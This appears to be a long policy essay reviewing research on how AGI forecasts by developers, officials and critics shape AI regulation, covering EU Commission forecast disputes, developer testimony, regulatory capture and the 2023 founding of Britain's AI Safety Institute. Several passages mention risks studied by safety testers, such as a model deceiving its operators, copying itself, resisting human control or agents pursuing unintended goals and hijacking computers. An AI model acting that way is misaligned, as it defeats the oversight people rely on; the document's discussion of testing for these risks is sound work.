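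A comparison of texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR concludes that all three are deterministic. MIRI expects extinction unless governments create an "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen expects abundance if governments do not interfere, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist. But these predictions are not fatalistic, because each depends on what people do. Climate scientists also describe what will happen if emissions continue, without implying that governments are powerless. The comparison better supports the narrower finding that each group sees only one solution, the one it already favoured.

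*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines a wider selection of 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, most from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people who feared catastrophe and five by critics of both, and three presented several views. The team looked for recurring themes, checked technical claims against AI research and asked what each theme implied for politics.

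They found four sets of assumptions. Writers treated human and artificial intelligence as comparable, described AI as if it acted by itself, made economic claims that favoured particular interests, and wrote about time in ways that left less room for democratic decisions. The second assumption appears in forecasts such as "AI will replace programmers", which leaves out the managers who would dismiss the programmers. A legislator who reads this may not think of regulating managers.

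The technical checks are useful but show less than they might seem to. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues point out, for example, that popular language models do not learn from their conversations, because developers fix the models' internal settings when training ends. This corrects a common misunderstanding, but it does not show how capable a model can be when training ends, which is what most capability forecasts are about.

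Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) selected their texts most systematically. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic publications for work on AI and existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. They found 233 items and removed 45 duplicates. They kept 110 articles after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these 81 articles, using a shared coding sheet.

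The researchers found bold claims with little support, including models of ever faster growth and speculative calculations of when disaster would occur. Some texts defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or its awareness of its own mortality, which nobody knows how to measure. Few discussed the data centres, companies and political decisions that any such future would require.

This is a serious criticism of the academic literature, but officials may not be reading that literature. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but they excluded these because they wanted peer-reviewed work. A weak journal article about machine consciousness is poor evidence of the quality of a forecast from METR or the AI Futures Project, which measure or define capabilities by the work AI can do.

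### How a forecast could narrow the choices

These studies share a critical argument about how forecasts give AI companies influence over regulation. When an executive predicts that AGI will arrive within a few years and change every part of life, they argue, outsiders cannot check the claim, and waiting for better evidence looks irresponsible because time seems short. If AGI is coming anyway, officials stop asking whether anyone should build it and start asking who should build it first and how safely. The people who seem best qualified to answer are already building it, so they help to write the rules. Those rules then deal with things their companies know how to do, such as testing models before release, and nobody asks who should own the computing infrastructure or whether some systems should exist at all.

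Barkett calls this loss of alternatives "foreclosure". He wants official forums where participants describe the decisions behind AI development as choices, and where companies must appear as businesses with interests to defend. Grba (2025) adds in *Insidious Imaginaries* that vague terms such as AGI leave room for unfounded claims, which sympathetic research institutes and an eager press then spread.

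Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues more bluntly that AGI is an illusion and that belief in it distorts digital governance. These claims need separate evidence, because the first is about machines and the second is about officials. Officials could misjudge their priorities even if AGI were real, and a mistaken belief in it could occasionally lead them to pass a sensible law.

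The Future of Life Institute, Representative Greg Casar and Amodei have all proposed bans or legal limits on the most advanced AI. Urgent forecasts seem to have made these drastic ideas easier to propose, whereas Barkett argues that forecasts remove alternatives from discussion. In 2024 Barkett could find no mention in Amodei's essay of a future with slower AI development, but two years later Amodei was asking for one. Amodei was still a chief executive telling the public how fast AI should go, so Barkett's point about authority holds up better than his point about alternatives.

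Other evidence suggests that the debate stayed open. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a 2023 study in which Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act, far more texts than any of the studies above. Different groups disagreed with one another and with the legislators about what AI is and how far the law should guide it.

Critics can reply that proposals to ban or slow superintelligence still leave out ownership, working conditions and the everyday use of AI. That may well be true. Researchers could test it by counting the proposals made in legislative hearings before and after a prominent forecast, but none of the six studies does so.

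Oldenburg and Papyshev propose that, as an alternative to relying on forecasts, governments keep public records of what AI systems do, try out policies on a small scale, revise them often and give people harmed by AI a clear way to get redress. One objection is that a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. They answer that nuclear regulators improved safety by studying accidents and near misses, but concede that the comparison may not hold for AI and leave the question open.

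### What the samples can support

Apart from Bareis and colleagues, the researchers mostly chose texts because they were prominent or typical of a position. This is a sensible way to learn what a kind of argument looks like, but it cannot show how common the argument is. We therefore cannot generalise from three manifestos to three movements, or from 31 English-language texts in a debate centred on Silicon Valley to the debate worldwide.

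Another problem is that studies can interpret the same person differently. Oldenburg and Papyshev use Andreessen as their example of someone who considers warnings about existential risk harmful, while Bareis and colleagues write that the ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice-President JD Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking. Perhaps both readings could be defended with a loose enough definition of the agenda, but the two teams would count influential "existential risk" voices differently.

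The largest gap in this research is in how texts relate to decisions. Oldenburg and Papyshev find deterministic thinking in the laws and policies of several countries, but say they do not know how it got there. They mention possible sources, including lobbying and the news media, and recommend interviewing the people involved. Barkett likewise says that he studied how executives write and has no evidence of how readers respond.

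Bareis and colleagues are less cautious. They say the idea of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy decisions, and their examples include a speech by the European Commission's president and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the non-profit Center for AI Safety helped to draft. Helping to draft a bill is direct involvement, which is much better evidence of influence than a shared phrase. A group worried about catastrophe therefore had access to legislators, but this was not enough to make the bill law, because the governor rejected it.

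### If AGI is feasible

Belsunces Gonçalves writes in one place that AGI's feasibility is controversial and in another that AGI "is not technically feasible". He cites researchers who think current methods can never produce general intelligence and others who think language models already have it. His argument that AGI has no clear definition undermines his claim that it is not feasible, because without a definition nobody can show that AGI is impossible, and a company cannot show that it is two years away either.

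Events up to late 2026, especially the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, make it harder to defend a confident claim that AGI is impossible. They do not prove that AGI will arrive, and in June 2026 Amodei was still attaching a condition to his forecast, although 2026 was the earliest year in it. But a government would now take a large risk by basing its policy on the assumption that AGI cannot be built.

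Most of the studies do not depend on that assumption. Barkett says he is not arguing that the two executives are wrong about AGI, and Garibay-Petersen and colleagues take no position on whether human and artificial intelligence are comparable.

| Claim | If AGI is infeasible | If AGI is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Governments present AI's advance as inevitable (Bareis and Katzenbach) | They are preparing for something that will never fully arrive | They may be right about the direction, but the pace and the uses are still choices |
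| Executives make their companies seem essential (Barkett) | They claim authority over a fiction | They claim authority over something real, without a public mandate |
| Promises of AGI are too vague to check (Belsunces Gonçalves) | Investors may go on paying for it for decades | Nobody can say when it has arrived, or when a law about it should apply |
| Rules aimed at AGI are aimed at an illusion (Mueller) | True | False |

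The concern about authority becomes more serious if the forecasts are right, because a company that can build AGI has far more power than one that only talks about it. Mueller's complaint about distortion could still hold in a weaker form, since governments might give AGI too much attention even if it is possible. To show that, a critic would also need a forecast, because how much attention AGI deserves depends partly on how likely it is and how soon it could come.

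## Developers as a source of forecasts

Developers testify to legislatures, send governments written submissions, publish essays and brief officials in person. Records of hearings, consultations and meetings sometimes show how an executive's forecast reaches an official, which studies of texts cannot show. In one case, a public body had to say whose forecasts it had relied on because of a request for documents.

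### From the company to the official

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He gave no date, but he proposed a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run it, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

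On 25 July, Dario Amodei gave the same subcommittee a forecast with a specific time frame. Anthropic had spent about six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei testified that current models could supply only some of the difficult steps, and not reliably, but that a simple extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that models would supply the remaining steps within two to three years. Senators could compare his account with those of two academics at the same hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, though both were also worried about advanced AI.

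In written submissions to governments, developers tie their forecasts to specific requests. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a national AI plan. Anthropic replied on 6 March that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that matched or exceeded those of Nobel laureates in most fields. The company asked for government testing of models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. The power target turns the forecast into a requirement, since the electricity has to be available when the AI is. The new power would also have benefited Anthropic even if powerful AI had been a decade away.

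The White House plan of July 2025 included testing for national security risks and measures to supply data centres with power. But the government had received more than 10,000 comments, and many other companies wanted electricity, so the overlap with Anthropic's proposals is weak evidence that its forecast date persuaded anybody.

Developers who publish forecasts in essays reach officials, investors and the public at once, without facing cross-examination. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on risks can keep up. Amodei's most specific forecast, reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, was that within six to 12 months, AI agents pursuing goals their makers did not intend could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds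 of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement that included authoritarian states. Altman backed him the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown.

On 23 September 2026, eleven days after the essay, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and warned it about the dangers of AI. The Council had heard a similar message in July 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told its members that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone.

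Developers also brief officials on systems that hardly anyone else has seen. In May 2026 Valdis Dombrovskis, the European commissioner for the economy, said that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the cyber capabilities and risks of a model preview, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. The Commission was still working out what this meant for European law and discussed whether European banks could get access to tests of their defences. Developers may have the most influence through closed briefings, which are also the hardest for researchers to study because they leave the least evidence.

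### The Commission president's forecast

In a speech about the EU budget on 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they "thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

Von der Leyen (2025) used the forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, she said that officials had assigned 90% of the budget in advance and that less than 4% was flexible. She gave AI as an example of a change that nobody could plan for, then cited storms, floods and heatwaves. The Commission later proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028–2034, which she called "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*.

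She argued that if the expected date had moved by 24 years in about five years, that was a reason to keep money in reserve, even if the new date was also wrong. The floods and heatwaves would have supported the same conclusion without any mention of AI, so it is hard to argue that the forecast changed the budget proposal.

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan contains a similar forecast, more closely tied to actual spending. In it, the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan was published the month before the speech, so the speech cannot have been the source of its wording.

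The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, asked the Commission for the documents behind the president's claim and waited about three months for an answer. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* gives the fullest account of that answer. The Commission cited scientific literature and its staff's professional knowledge, and named Bengio, Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia.

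On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract a statement about AI. The letter had 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 within a week. The Czech blogger peberanek reproduces the central passage in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. In it, the signatories say that von der Leyen relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, and call their claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

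The letter leaves out Bengio, the staff and the literature, which makes the Commission look more dependent on people selling AI than its own answer indicates. Bengio is a university professor and Turing Award winner who had no AI product to sell. Still, three of the four named sources ran companies that gain when people expect rapid progress, and a list of names does not show that anyone weighed the sources against each other. The 2047 median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is very close to the date the president had presented as out of date. "Next year" was much nearer to Anthropic's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027, which it had given the White House two months earlier.

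A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", so plans should allow for several scenarios. The reply clarified the president's claim but did not retract it. The planning advice is sensible, and "approach human reasoning" is a weaker claim than human-level AI. *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had included a similarly charitable reading, that she was moving towards shorter timelines in general. However, the spokesperson did not defend the date the president had given.

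The reply to the ICCL caused a second dispute because one of its links appeared to come from ChatGPT. The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not disclosed its use of AI. The Commission answered that its staff use AI with human oversight, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. Science|Business reports another sourcing problem, in which the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, appeared to cite a discredited study when she said that AI increased patenting. The Commission referred to a Nature article that does not mention AI's effect on patents.

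Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of the letter's supporters, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such speculation costs taxpayers money. They cite, among other examples, about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own text-generating system and nearly €200 million paid to Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services. The cloud payments date from 2020 to 2024, so a speech in 2025 could not have caused them. The planned data centres are a better example, because building them would commit land and electricity for decades. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

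Once an official repeats a forecast, other people can cite the official. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) opens with von der Leyen's sentence as a sign that AGI had reached the centre of politics, and ends by recommending that she commission a report on preparing for it. Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 sources and reached a different forecast, a plausible window of 2030 to 2040 or possibly earlier, so the Commission was not simply getting its own claim back from a research organisation, as could easily have happened.

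### The argument from interest

Forecasts help companies raise capital. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told prospective investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Three months later Amodei described to the Senate the dangers of models from the same period. The two forecasts are compatible, and he may have believed both, but even the warning advertised a powerful product. The essay of September 2026 came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for a marketing ploy.

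Forecasts can also make the forecaster seem an indispensable adviser, much as Barkett argued about the two chief executives' essays of 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. That is probably true, and it also puts his own profession at the centre of the solution. Quartz read his earlier essay, from January 2026, partly as a "positioning statement". Yet that essay lists AI companies among the risks, an admission Amodei called "somewhat awkward", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The admission may have made Anthropic look more candid than its rivals, but it also gave legislators a reason to regulate the company.

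Campaigners have also objected to advisers' conflicts of interest in Brussels. Euronews (2025) reported a complaint about consultancies helping to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In June 2026 a group of organisations asked the Commission to dismiss Jim Hagemann Snabe, its envoy for industrial AI, on similar grounds (The Good Lobby, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy*, 2026). Both complaints concern the kind of access that would let a forecast influence a rule, though neither shows that anyone got a job because of a forecast.

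The third advantage comes from rules that hurt rivals more. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up earning $50 million. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture in this way. LeCun had an interest too, because strict licensing might have stopped Meta from giving away the weights of its models. Chinese critics make the same argument about countries. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic supported such restrictions in its 2025 submission.

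Many proposals would avoid burdening start-ups by exempting small developers. In 2023, Altman asked the Senate to put regulatory pressure on companies like his own, OpenAI. The Californian bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leading developers first. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic, after winning amendments, concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

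Companies' private requests are more revealing than their general calls for regulation. In June 2023 TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before, which argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI was trying to avoid the strictest duties in the AI Act, and the final law did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In May 2025, two years after proposing licences, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then he was forecasting AGI with more confidence. A nearer danger should have strengthened the case for licences, so his forecasts alone cannot explain the change. He may have changed his mind about licensing, or he may have been responding to a similar change of opinion in Washington.

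### What interviews show about capture

The most direct research on the subject is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study by Kevin Wei and colleagues. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the United States, asking which outcomes would count as capture, which industry actors influence policy, and whether and how those actors try to bring about capture. They then counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence. The table's last column adds examples of how a forecast could be used in each channel, which are not from the study.

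| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How a forecast could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Officials discuss future catastrophe before present harms, or growth before either |
| Advocacy | 13 | A lobbyist cites a date to argue for or against a bill |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers who might challenge the date depend on company money |
| Information management | 9 | The company chooses which test results officials see |
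| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to a famous founder |
| Media capture | 7 | Journalists repeat a forecast to keep their access |

The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. This fits poorly with the popular theory that developers exaggerate danger to get heavy rules. It fits better with a complaint by Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the US cybersecurity agency until June 2026. He told Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, that technology executives phone the president when they dislike a planned policy, and that the policy may then be changed or dropped.

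Seventeen interviews are enough to identify possible channels of influence but not to measure how much each one matters. Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of them, possibly because it is easy to see. Information management is harder for outsiders to notice, so it could matter more than its count suggests. The study also did not trace any particular forecast to a particular rule. Lobbying disclosures show that OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but not what its lobbyists predicted.

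### The case for listening to developers

Developers know things that others don't, because they see a model months before its release and know how much computing power they have ordered for the next one. In 2026, the Commission went to Anthropic to understand the cyber capabilities of the company's preview model, six months after the scientists had criticised the Commission for trusting Anthropic's chief executive. A ministry that refused to hear interested parties would have learned about that model late. The Commission could have asked several developers the same written questions and had independent specialists check the answers.

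Amodei was also concerned about AI risk before he started his company. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 while working at Google, five years before Anthropic existed. Altman blogged in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he wrote privately to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, suggests that Altman believed his own warnings, but it also shows him using them, even in private, as a reason to start a company.

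Some warnings have come with sacrifices by the developer, such as the training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026. Five months earlier, US authorities had forced the company to block access to its latest models over national security concerns, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. Officials may have had their own evidence, but Anthropic's public warnings about the dangers of its products may also have influenced them.

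A pause does not always hurt a developer commercially, though. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of possible misuse, and released it in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay brought the company far more publicity than the model alone would have. A developer well ahead of its competitors also loses less by waiting, and gains if they have to wait too.

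Some independent forecasters think that developers are not alarmed enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that very low risk would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, while Amodei seems to believe that domestic measures could achieve it. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and objects most to the part of Amodei's position that lets his company keep building. Lifland's criticism suggests that developers' warnings are not pure promotion, since one might expect informed outsiders to tone down promotional warnings, and Lifland, who has spent years on the question, considers these too mild.

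### Employees and former employees

Staff are a separate source because they see much of the same evidence as their executives but do not speak for the company. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold important information about their systems' capabilities and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked for a safe way to report concerns and an end to agreements that forbid criticism. OpenAI's exit agreements had let it threaten to take away shares that departing staff had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign his exit agreement and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024, after Vox reported it.

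In July 2026, staff at AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei published an essay with almost the same title two months later. This sequence is evidence against the idea that the call to slow down began as an executive's message to investors, although colleagues may have been discussing it with him for months. By mid-September, according to Sanger and Volz, more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for the industry to slow down and the government to step in. They are not 1,300 independent forecasters, because many of them read the same papers and some work in the same buildings.

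A warning is harder to dismiss as advertising when it comes from someone who resigns. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, left in September 2026 and accused both companies of professing concern while speeding towards "superhuman systems that can hack anything". NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its research on keeping AI aligned with human goals, publicly put the risk of mass extinction within a decade above 10%. His statement was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares.

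David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting regulation. Huang blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears. Sanger and Volz report no evidence for either charge, and both men had interests of their own. In Huang's case, a slowdown would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. The year before, the Commission had listed Huang among its sources for rapid progress. A chip maker can profit from the belief that AI is advancing quickly, unless people conclude that the advance should stop.

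Employees have interests too. Those who still hold shares gain if the company succeeds, and those who leave may build a new career on their warnings. They may also know only their own part of the company. For example, an engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour may know little about the chips and electricity that will limit the next model.

### Telling a warning from promotion

A warning that would sound the same whether or not the speaker believed it tells the listener nothing about sincerity. Suppose an official starts with a 50% belief that a developer is sincere. If sincere and merely promotional companies would each issue a public warning 90% of the time, the official hears the warning and stays at 50%. Suppose next that the company delays a profitable model, and that 30% of sincere companies would do so but only 10% of promotional ones. The official's belief should then rise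 to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 75%.

These percentages are invented, and a real executive can be both sincere and promotional. But the calculation shows the value of looking for behaviour that would make little commercial sense for someone who did not believe the forecast.

A good first check on whether a company believes its own forecasts would be to compare what it tells different audiences. If it gave investors later dates or smaller risks in its prospectus than it gave the Senate in testimony, officials should trust the testimony less, because securities law punishes misleading statements to investors. Minutes and internal emails would be better evidence, but they usually emerge only through lawsuits. Researchers could also compare the timing of changes in a company's forecasts with its funding rounds. Predicted dates that moved closer before each round and further away afterwards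 would suggest promotion, while dates that moved in response to new test results, including results that made the company's product look worse, would suggest honest forecasting.

A company's lobbying also helps show whether it believes its own forecasts. A company that forecasts catastrophe and supports a binding rule that would stop its most profitable model has given better evidence of belief than one that supports regulation in principle but fights each bill. Researchers would need drafts and meeting notes to make this comparison, since a company can publicly endorse a bill after getting the clauses that would have cost it money removed.

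None of this would show whether the forecast is right, since Coxon could be sincere but mistaken about the danger, and a chief executive could promote his company with a date that turns out to be correct. In 2025 the Commission had to judge both whether forecasters were sincere and whether their forecasts were right. The names it gave the ICCL were not enough to establish either.

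## Case histories of the AI summits and safety institutes

In March 2023 the British government planned to regulate AI lightly and help companies adopt it. By November it had hosted a summit on catastrophic risks from AI and opened a state institute to test advanced models. A case history of those eight months can establish the order of events, who met whom and which reasons people gave at the time.

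### Britain in 2023

The British government was concerned about AGI before the open letters of 2023. In its national AI strategy of September 2021, it promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, but it did not set up a testing body in response. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and on 13 March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products.

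Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio. The institute asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them, a passage quoted in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025). Roussel and colleagues note that it also warned that competition was pushing laboratories to cut corners on safety. According to *(Un)Stable Diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024), the letter framed press coverage of AI for months. It had no visible effect on the government's white paper of 29 March, which proposed no new regulator and, for the time being, no new law.

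On 24 April Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. The announcement mentioned safe and reliable AI, but it was mostly about building national capability and getting foundation models into public services and the economy.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street, and the official statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Six days later all three executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. On 5 June Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Sunak on AI, said in a television interview that models two years away could pose threats that would kill many people. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The following week he said the three executives' companies had agreed to give Britain early access to their models for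 safety research.

The government published a short statement about the Downing Street meeting but no minutes. The executives may have persuaded Sunak, or he may have invited them because he had already made up his mind.

In June he chose Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier Hogarth had written an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Hogarth later reported that when he arrived, the department employed one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI. In September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its second progress report, from late October, it called itself a "start-up inside government", with 11 partner organisations and a mission from the prime minister to build a team that could evaluate risks at the frontier. It gave its age as 18 weeks, which counts from late June, about when Hogarth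 started, and leaves out the months when its main job was to promote AI.

The government also published papers on the risks before the summit. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, by the Government Office for Science, set out five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. The scenarios differed in how capable the systems were, who controlled them, how safe they were, how widely people used them and how well countries cooperated. The paper concluded that the evidence was too thin to rule out a threat to human existence from future systems, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast of such a threat. Sunak was similarly careful in his speech of 26 October announcing the institute, when he said that people should not be losing sleep over a loss of control.

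Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 November that warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. The next day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to cooperate on safety testing. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presents the institute as Britain's contribution to that agreement.

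The institute's founding paper, UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), sets its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances. Its remit covers the most advanced current capabilities "and any future developments". The paper names four areas for early tests:

- misuse, such as help with cybercrime or weapons;
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
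- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or help to create more powerful systems.

Officials said loss of control might emerge unexpectedly as systems became more capable. In her foreword, technology secretary Michelle Donelan quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

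The institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one. The government promised to continue the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

The institute's mission rests on a warning that AI may surprise people, which is very hard to disprove, rather than on a dated forecast, which can turn out to be wrong. This made the institute easier to defend later, but it also made it harder to say when the institute would no longer be needed.

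### Invitations and scope

About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, all by invitation. Sunak named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as companies that would join him, and he ended the event in conversation with Musk. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) objects that governments treat chief executives as impartial guides to a technology their companies sell. Before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, had signed a letter calling it a missed opportunity and complaining that it left out the people most affected by AI.

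Some critics of the industry did attend, including the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. A common reply is that the companies had to attend because testing depended on their consent. A small meeting may also have made it easier to get American and Chinese ministers to agree on a text. These are good reasons to invite companies and keep the guest list short, but they do not explain why workers' representatives had so few of the places.

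The other main complaint was about scope. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that tracks harm from automated decisions, Marsh argued that the summit focused on hypothetical futures while people were already suffering from faulty decisions about welfare, credit and policing. Donelan had defended the focus by saying that nobody had done in-depth international work solely on the frontier. Marsh answered that many well-funded organisations, often with links to technology companies, already worked on catastrophic risk, so the government was backing people who already had plenty of influence.

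Marsh illustrates the imbalance by comparing spending. Technology companies spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million. The figures show that companies have far more money to make themselves heard, but most of the €113 million had nothing to do with catastrophic AI, and some of it paid for opposition to AI rules of any kind. Marsh also accepts that governments should consider speculative threats to national security. He thought the agreement on testing could even help the EU, because outside tests would make it harder for companies to rely on their own assessments.

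On its first anniversary, the AI Safety Institute responded to the charge of speculation by saying that "AI safety isn't sci-fi." Its staff argued that if people worry a model might help with cyberattacks or resist human control, someone should measure whether it can. This is a strong reply to the claim that such risks are too speculative for a public body to study, but a weaker one to Marsh's complaint about priorities, because a team that spends a month testing for loss of control cannot spend that month on welfare algorithms.

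In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey draw on more than a decade of giving evidence to consultations in Britain and Canada. They compare policymaking to a play in which the scene keeps changing. British officials wanted to discuss ethical principles in the mid-2010s, existential risk by 2023, and safety by the end of that year. An expert could prepare for one topic and find that officials had moved on to another.

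Powell had worked on JUST AI, a project at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The project funded work on racial justice and held discussions on disability and the environmental impact of AI. Officials found little use for this work at the time. A year after the project closed, environmental impact had become a policy topic, but the right to refuse an AI system was still marginal.

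In 2023 Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told a parliamentary committee that more than 300 meetings or consultations had informed his AI bill. The researcher Andrew Clement obtained the list, which showed that most of the meetings were with industry and took place after the bill's release. McKelvey found his name on it for a conversation he had thought was merely friendly, also held after the bill was public. Powell and McKelvey use the term "consultation theatre" for exercises that let a government look responsive without changing its policy.

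To support the bill, Champagne also told the committee to read the pause letter that Bengio had signed, "warning us that we need to take action". The minister had introduced the bill in 2022, before the letter was published, so the letter could at most have helped to speed it up. Parliament never passed the bill.

Powell and McKelvey are open about their frustration and mention that neither was invited to Bletchley. Their experience is good evidence of how a consultation can work, but not of what ministers would have done after a better one. They also treat the EU's AI Act as part of the turn to risk in 2023, although the European Commission had proposed a law based on levels of risk in 2021. The warnings of 2023 changed what the state tested much more than what companies had to do. Powell and McKelvey usefully observe that Bletchley may have had a negligible effect on British regulation,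 which still followed the principles of the March white paper.

### How other governments adopted the model

On 1 November 2023, the day the summit opened, US vice-president Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. She also argued that an older patient who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm faces an existential threat too. Her government was adopting much the same kind of body as Britain while openly questioning Britain's emphasis. It placed the institute in the Commerce Department with an initial budget of about $10 million, a small fraction of the British taskforce's. The two institutes later jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under voluntary agreements.

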